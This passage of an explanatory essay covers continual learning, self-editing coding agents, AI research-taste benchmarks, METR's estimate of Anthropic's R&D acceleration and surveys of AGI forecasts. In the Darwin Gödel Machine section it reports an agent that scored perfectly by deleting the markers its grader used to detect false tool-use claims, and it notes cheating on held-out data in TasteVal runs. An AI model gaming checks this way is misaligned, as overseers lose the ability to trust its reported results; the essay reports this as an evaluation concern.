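A network that trains for long enough can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and others reported in *Nature* in 2024 that a network given 2,000 picture-sorting tasks in a row fell from 89% accuracy on an early task to 77% on the last. They largely prevented this by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values. Sutton's confidence that forgetting is curable looks reasonable given such results, though all of these experiments involve far less learning than a person does in a working life.

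### What notes can replace

If the weights don't change, anything a model learns has to be stored outside them to last, usually as text. A model can learn a lot from such text. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model learned to translate English into it about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

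A context window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading, while a working year is about 2,000 hours. Enlarging the window takes much more computation because in the standard design the network compares each token with every earlier one, so ten times as much text means about a hundred times as many comparisons.

A folder of notes can grow much larger, and agents that revise their notes get better. The agent in *Memento-Skills* stores its skills as files and rewrites them when they fail. This raised its score from 52.3% to 66.0% on GAIA, a test of assistant tasks, and from 17.9% to 38.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

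But a note helps only if the agent finds it at the right moment, and it can contain only what someone could put into words. After ten years in the job, the garden's treasurer might sense that a set of accounts is wrong before she can say why. Looking things up is also a poor basis for learning more, just as a traveller with a phrasebook can order dinner but can't follow a conversation well enough to pick up new words from it.

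Some researchers have therefore tried to move the contents of the notes into the model's weights. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and others at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that improved its answers. The model then correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passages without being shown the text again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied more.

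Idan Shenfeld and others (2026) had more success at avoiding this by using a model as its own teacher. One copy has a worked demonstration in its input, and they train another copy, which can't see the demonstration, to respond in the same way. A single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method lets a model retain what it learns from its input, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. People still have to supply the demonstrations and run the training.

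### Whether lasting learning is the main missing piece

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel gave models' failure to improve with use as a reason he didn't expect AGI soon. He had tried to get models to help with his podcast and rated them five out of ten at simple language tasks. That would be acceptable in a new employee, who would improve with practice, but the models don't. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next student, who has never played. He argued that students couldn't learn to play this way, however good the advice became.

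Patel admitted that models do learn his preferences during a long session. His complaint is that the models lose these preferences when the session ends. Sutton and Khurram Javed argue more generally that the world is so much bigger than any agent that nobody can prepare one in advance for everything it will meet, so it has to keep learning.

Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that broad training and long contexts might solve the problem. He gave the example of programming, where a model can read the whole codebase and so find most of what a human newcomer would have to learn on the job. Patel replied that few other jobs keep such a complete record. Both are probably right about programming, but it is unclear how much of other kinds of work people could write down if they had a reason to.

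Frequent retraining could fill some of the gap. If a developer releases a new version every few months, trained partly on what went wrong with the last one, customers see a system that improves with experience, though in jumps. But the developer's staff decide what the new version learns, and they won't teach it the habits of one community garden.

Models with frozen weights have also achieved far more since Patel's essay than one would expect if all difficult work required lasting learning. None of the proofs of 2026 required a model to remember anything from a month earlier. An agent would meet Patel's standard if it were much better in its sixth month in a job than in its first, but the memory experiments so far cover much shorter periods.

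Retraining also changes which system is learning. If AI built each new version, the models and the laboratory together would be extending their own abilities, even though no single model's weights changed during use.

### An agent that edits its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an extreme version of this in 2003. His Gödel machine could rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the change would make it more successful on average. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable version remained out of reach until language-model agents arrived. The proof is the difficult part because, for example, a programmer can be fairly sure that a better file viewer will help to fix bugs, but nobody knows how to prove it.

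*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its starting point is a single coding agent, made of a frozen language model and a simple harness that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and agents that have had few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement, such as a way to view part of a file.
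3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries to solve a set of programming problems.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, while the first agent solved 20%. On another programming test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included finer editing tools and a step that produced several fixes and chose among them. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only its current best agent would have discarded them.

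An agent makes each change with the tools it already has, so a better editing tool makes the next change easier. The agent literally extended itself this way, without any change to the model's weights, but the possible gains were limited. By the end of 2025, new models were scoring about 80% on SWE-bench with simple harnesses, so the weights, which the agent could not change, mattered more than its tools.

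The rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents were fixed too. Later systems loosen some of these constraints. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-agent, which builds new tools while it works on a problem. In a system called Hyperagents, the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls such systems "fully open-ended", which overstates their openness as long as people still choose the tests.

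The tests need protection as well. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect the false claims. Unlike an evolving wasp, which can't change what counts as survival, a program that edits its own code may be able to alter the evidence of its success.

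### Choosing the next experiment

Better harnesses are a small part of AI research. Much of the rest is deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures that skill separately from programming, using eight new research tasks on subjects such as selecting text for pretraining and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in every run) carries it out on one chip and reports back. Each run gets 40 hours of chip time.

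Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding agent. They paid the experts to read up on the subject first and did not let them use AI to design experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, at about $282 per run compared with $9,123 for a human. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because scores varied enormously between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. The model is compared with the best of two or three experts, which is a lower standard than the best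 of 24 would be.

Since December 2025, this measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So the models have recently improved more at reaching good results quickly than at reaching better ones.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, and none of roughly 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, had a main component that was new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined published methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. They combined existing methods in 72% of their submissions, altered an existing method in 8%, and followed a known recipe in the rest. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method, or most good research may not require invention.

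The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also depended on a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

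TasteVal assigns every researcher a problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose one. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to identify the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Experts can be wrong, but the result suggests that models are weaker at judging proposals than at carrying them out.

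### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR tried to measure directly what happens to a laboratory when thousands of copies of a model work in it, which a benchmark can't show. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

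METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the best models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, a gain of 10 points a year would have become 19. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models made a difference, since an earlier estimate without the newest ones was about 1.7.

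The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the change. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

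METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution, and AI raised that to 2 times. Readers can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

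*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff described a much larger effect on their own work, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Both figures can be true. If an improvement used to take ten days of human work and ten days of waiting for training runs, doing the human work 12 times faster cuts the total from 20 days to about 10.8, which is less than a doubling in speed.

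Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, inferring from the doubling how much help researchers must be getting. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If methods used to supply half of the progress and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that progress in methods depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, so it rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate of progress in methods therefore takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.

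Because the easiest improvements go first, keeping up the faster pace takes still more, and Cotra settles on roughly 10 times. She notes that this agrees well with the staff's 12. The agreement supports her calculation only weakly, since one number comes from a simple model and the other from staff members' emoji responses.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said that the model was far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI. This conflicts with METR's finding less than it seems to, because if AI caused 80% of a doubling, it did not cause a full one, and Anthropic's most capable model in October may not have been Opus 5.5.

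### Goals, tests and chips

The bee in the original comparison can't redesign bees, but AI systems now do a large share of the work of designing their successors. Step 2 can therefore fit a single frozen model, but it poorly describes the models and their developers together. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

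People decide what the next model should be good at, how much to spend on it, and what counts as an improvement. The last decision is hard to hand over to an AI system, because the system may learn to satisfy the test without making the intended improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn had to check their runs for cheating, and the most common form was training on data that the rules reserved for checking progress. If a laboratory relied on a flawed test for several generations of models, their scores could keep rising while the models improved at something other than what the laboratory intended.

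People also supply the hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that doubling speed mainly with more AI labour rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any such gain. A shortage could still slow progress later, as more ideas compete for the same chips. If the benefits of some methods only appear in much larger training runs, even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for someone to build the next data centre.

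## What experts forecast, and how their forecasts have fared

Step 6 of the argument, that general AI is far away, is a forecast, and researchers have been collecting experts' forecasts on this question for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

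AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. The survey's best-known question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey, from December 2024.

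The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from the spring of 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines predictions from anyone who submits them, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares Metaculus's figures with those of several other groups. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is at the early end of the range, and his latest forecast appears in Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

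| Date | Who answered | What they were forecasting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Published AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| October 2023 | Other researchers in the same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| December 2024 | Published AI researchers | AI can solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 50% by about 2054 |
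| February 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | One AI system meets four conditions, including skill with robots | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| February 2026 | 59 people at a summit of AI safety leaders | AGI | Half of them put the 50% date between about 2032 and 2037 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms leading professionals in every desk job | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
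| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2047 |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |

These dates are almost 90 years apart, but hardly any two rows describe the same event.

### Sixty-nine years between tasks and jobs

In the table's two answers from October 2023, the 50% date for all occupations is 69 years later than the one for all tasks. This is strange because a job is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to a difference between the two groups. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and don't know what causes it.

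They mention two differences between the questions that may matter. Only the people forecasting HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, such as a world war. Before the people forecasting full automation gave a date, they answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs.

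80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a world in which a few people keep working in roles like the priesthood, but the instructions told them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. The answers about AI researchers are also hard to explain this way, because being human is no particular advantage in work like debugging a training run. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, while the median respondent to the other question gave a 30% chance that machines could do *every* task by then.

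The form of the question mattered too. AI Impacts gave half the respondents a set of probabilities and asked for dates. The other half got dates and had to supply probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out the raw answers about HLMI:

- People who supplied dates typically gave a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
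- People who supplied probabilities typically gave 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

Respondents put the same event 20 or 40 years away, depending on which part of the question they had to fill in. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Neither version of the question is obviously right, though people who see "within 40 years" may well take it as a hint that 40 years is a reasonable timeframe.

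Adamczewski also found that people have reported the HLMI result far more widely than the occupations result. That may be why "2047" became well known as the experts' date for human-level AI and "2116" didn't, although both came from the same survey.

### Turning three answers into a curve

Each survey respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues calculated the single date of 2047 from these in two stages.

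They first fitted a curve to each person's three answers, to estimate what that person would have said about other years. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with only two adjustable numbers, so the fitted curve generally can't match all three answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that match all three answers, and the overall result barely changed, because such errors mostly cancel out across so many people.

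The other stage is pooling the forecasts, where the choices matter more. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose three people give chances of 2%, 10% and 90% for 2050. The average is 34%, which is far from all three answers, while the median of 10% doesn't reflect how confident the third person is.

Averaging the dates would be worse, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For the automation of all occupations, the mean was 784,000 years.

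Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric one is about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric one falls to about 1%. That seems right if the second person has grounds for such confidence. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, and for nearly every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

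Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very little confidence that it's an improvement. He also merges the questions about tasks and occupations because they cover nearly the same thing. On his analysis, the experts give full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% date is 26 years later than the famous 2047 date, entirely because he analyzes the same survey differently.

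He thinks the spread of opinion is more informative than any date in the middle, and his own figures seem to support this. A quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On the question about occupations, one large group gave answers near 0% for 2080 and 2100, and another gave answers near 100%. When answers split this way, an average of 50% reflects the disagreement between the groups and matches hardly anyone's opinion.

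### Working through the LEAP forecast

The LEAP panel's definition of AGI is more exact. It requires a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it would replace.

The word "every" makes this standard demanding. A system that outdid nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but only matched the average psychotherapist wouldn't meet it. But the system wouldn't need a robot body, which the Metaculus question requires.

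People often shorten the panel's answer to "AGI by 2050", which is wrong. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date *if* it does. The experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065, on the same assumption. To get the overall chances, we have to multiply by 0.8:

- By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

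The overall chance reaches 50% halfway between the last two figures, so if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the overall median is about 2057. This is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and possibly no expert on the panel holds exactly this combination of views.

The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion, because the event was defined as more than half of LEAP panelists agreeing that AGI exists. The institute uses this test because AGI is a vague concept and somebody has to decide whether it has arrived. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five more years to agree should answer 2040. Such a delay is quite likely, since OpenAI's president has already said that AGI is here and many researchers disagree.

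The results of such questions are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as the probability of the scenario. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think the scenario has almost no chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

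### Who gets asked

Who answers a survey can also skew its results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so this bias could matter a lot.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to think it didn't. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the project paid people to take part, which brings in some who don't care about the subject. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The project also looked up details of people who hadn't replied, and found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer. Those who did answer expected HLMI sooner than other respondents,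 so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how to forecast it. A specialist in one kind of algorithm may have thought very little about trends across the field. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but know less about AI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, using the Metaculus definition. According to 80,000 Hours, they had also made predictions about the growth of computing power that soon proved false.

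Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, and their definition of general AI has problems. It requires robotic skill, which is lagging, but not the ability to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. A system could therefore fail to meet the definition even if it could do most office work, or meet it without being able to do that work. The site's median forecast for general AI was 50 years away as recently as 2020. By February 2026 it was seven years away, although the predicted date had moved two years later over the previous twelve months.

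Many of the safety leaders chose their careers because they expected powerful AI fairly soon, so it would be surprising if they gave late dates. Half of their answers fall within a five-year range, but they may agree only because they have read the same arguments.

The heads of AI companies know the most about unreleased models, but they also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate, since predicting early dates helps them raise money. Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* in October that he was "updating nearer and nearer". According to Kanchwala, he had given three to five years earlier in 2026, though other outlets quote longer ranges from around then. Some of the change is due to time passing. If he said three to five years in early 2026, he meant 2029 to 2031, while his October range of two to three years means late 2028 to late 2029. The early end has moved by a few months and the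 late end by more than a year.

People inside and outside the companies also disagree about what happens once AI does AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the staff of the leading laboratories. The laboratory staff may know something the academics don't, or they may have joined because they already expected explosive growth, and interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

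The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents, who don't build AI, expect AGI-like systems within a few years. Their expectations matter for policy but add little evidence about when such systems will arrive, because the respondents presumably got much of their information from the companies and forecasters already in the table.

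### The maths problem that came 28 years early

A few of the events in these surveys have now happened, so we can check those forecasts. The biggest miss was in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the December 2024 survey, researchers pushed the date out to about 2054, despite a year of rapid progress.

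The milestone forecast for 2054 was reached in 2026. On 8 September, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's disputed result on Navier–Stokes, one of the prize problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed in November. Some respondents may have meant a machine working without a mathematician's guidance, but even on that reading, 2054 would be hard to defend after the October results.

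Other forecasters did badly too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when the LEAP experts were asked a similar question in 2025, about a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of them gave it a chance of 81% or more and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits that he had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who got it right, with a forecast in July 2025 that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

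The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast like Todd's. It is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Todd's 7% forecast scores (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, where the worst possible score is 1. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One bad score doesn't prove much, because events with a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time, but many misses in the same direction are informative.

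### Scoring the last eighteen months

Todd, who wrote a widely read article in March 2025 on the case for AGI by 2030, went back in October 2026 to see how he and others had done. Most of the forecasts he checked were too slow:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
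| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

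Todd had been more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel on both benchmarks. The forecast about software tasks was nearly out of date before the survey closed. The record was 1.5 hours when the panelists began answering on 20 April, and METR published the new figure, for Anthropic's Mythos model, three days before the deadline.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the company heads said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that many people thought absurdly fast, has done well. Its authors estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it described, but revenue has grown faster than it projected. It had the largest AI company earning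 $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When a model goes from 2% to 4% on a test, it's tempting to expect another two points next year. But the model has doubled its score, and the same rate of improvement would take it from 10% to 20%. (This can't go on for ever, since no score can pass 100%. Near the middle of the scale, doubling the *odds* takes a model from 50% to about 67%.)

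This scorecard warrants some caution because Todd picked the questions, and several are about maths and programming, where AI has improved most. The misses aren't independent either. If one burst of progress in reinforcement learning raised the scores on both benchmarks, lengthened the software tasks AI could complete and brought in more customers, then those four misses reflect a single failure to foresee it.

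### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. By September, it had settled five well-known predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were all too early:

- In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within about five years.
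- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The two records are compatible because they cover different kinds of forecast. The ledger lists the most publicized predictions, and people get attention for saying that something will happen very soon. Todd mostly scored numbers that panelists submitted on a form. The failed predictions also tend to be about jobs and whole professions, while the successful or overcautious ones tend to be about tests. Hinton's is the clearest example of a failed prediction about a profession, since he was an expert on the technology and had no product to sell.

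Researchers as a group haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Grace and colleagues compared the later surveys with the one from 2016, and for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all of them, the expected date had moved later. After ChatGPT appeared, forecasts moved earlier. In 2022, researchers thought AI would be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027. In 2023, they said 2025, although AI could arguably already do it.

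That swing also shows how loosely the long-range dates depend on the short-range ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. If the researchers had based their HLMI dates on progress in particular tasks, it's hard to see how a one-year change in the task dates could have led to a 13-year change for HLMI. More likely, ChatGPT changed their general impression of how close human-level AI was. The LEAP panel has been much steadier. Its experts were asked twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and the rating from those who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

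### Whether a good record on benchmarks counts

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that we can't use people's accuracy in forecasting benchmarks to decide whose AGI dates to adopt. People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted 2025 benchmark scores about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

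This makes sense if we ask what a benchmark result can tell us. By Bayes' rule, a result changes the odds between two views by a factor of

P(result, if the first view is right) / P(result, if the second is right)

If people who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2060 both thought a score of 40% was likely, the factor is close to 1, and a score of 40% is almost no evidence about which of them is right. They disagree about how far a system with a high score still is from AGI, not about next year's scores.

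The solution of a Millennium Prize problem should count for more, because people disagreed beforehand about how likely it was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that those who expected AGI early had given a solution by the end of 2026 a 20% chance, and those who expected AGI late had given it 4%. The solution would then be five times as likely under the early view, and someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now be about 83% confident in the early one. But someone who expected AGI late could also have expected AI to succeed at maths first, since a computer can check a proof, and the result would then hardly change their mind.

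Todd's rule of thumb is that developments take one to three times as long as company leaders predict. Applied to Hassabis's two to three years, it gives a range from late 2028 to 2035, which includes the Metaculus median. However, the rule is based on predictions about the next six months, mostly of things the companies were already building, whereas Hassabis is predicting something nobody has built.

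Most forecasters, Todd included, have been right so far about one thing, that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. LEAP's definition of AGI is also economic, since it requires AI to do the work of every desk job at an affordable price. The panel's accuracy on economic effects is therefore a reason not to pull its AGI date forward by 28 years just because the mathematicians' problem was solved early.

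## Why forecasts differ by decades

Survey answers differ partly because people are forecasting different events, but forecasters also disagree about what the evidence means. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared their views on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Those aren't quite the same event, but thirteen years is a big gap between two people who follow the same research.

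### How METR measures a time horizon

Many short forecasts start from METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
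3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the agent's chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

If b were 1 and h were 27 hours, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take 6.75 hours, a quarter of h.

A time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time on average, measured by how long the task takes people. Agents usually finish several times faster. Their success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task might take much less time for someone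 who already knows the project.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The original tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR added longer ones. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

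### Extending the line

If the horizon doubles every d months, it takes d × log₂(H/27) months to grow from 27 hours to H hours. A work month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away and a work year of 2,000 hours is 6.2.

| Horizon at 50% success | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | About 9 months (September 2027) | About 18 months (mid-2028) |
| 2,000 hours | About 22 months (autumn 2028) | About 43 months (mid-2030) |

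Even at the slower pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would reach a work year by 2030, so the choice of doubling time can't explain why some people expect AGI decades later than others.

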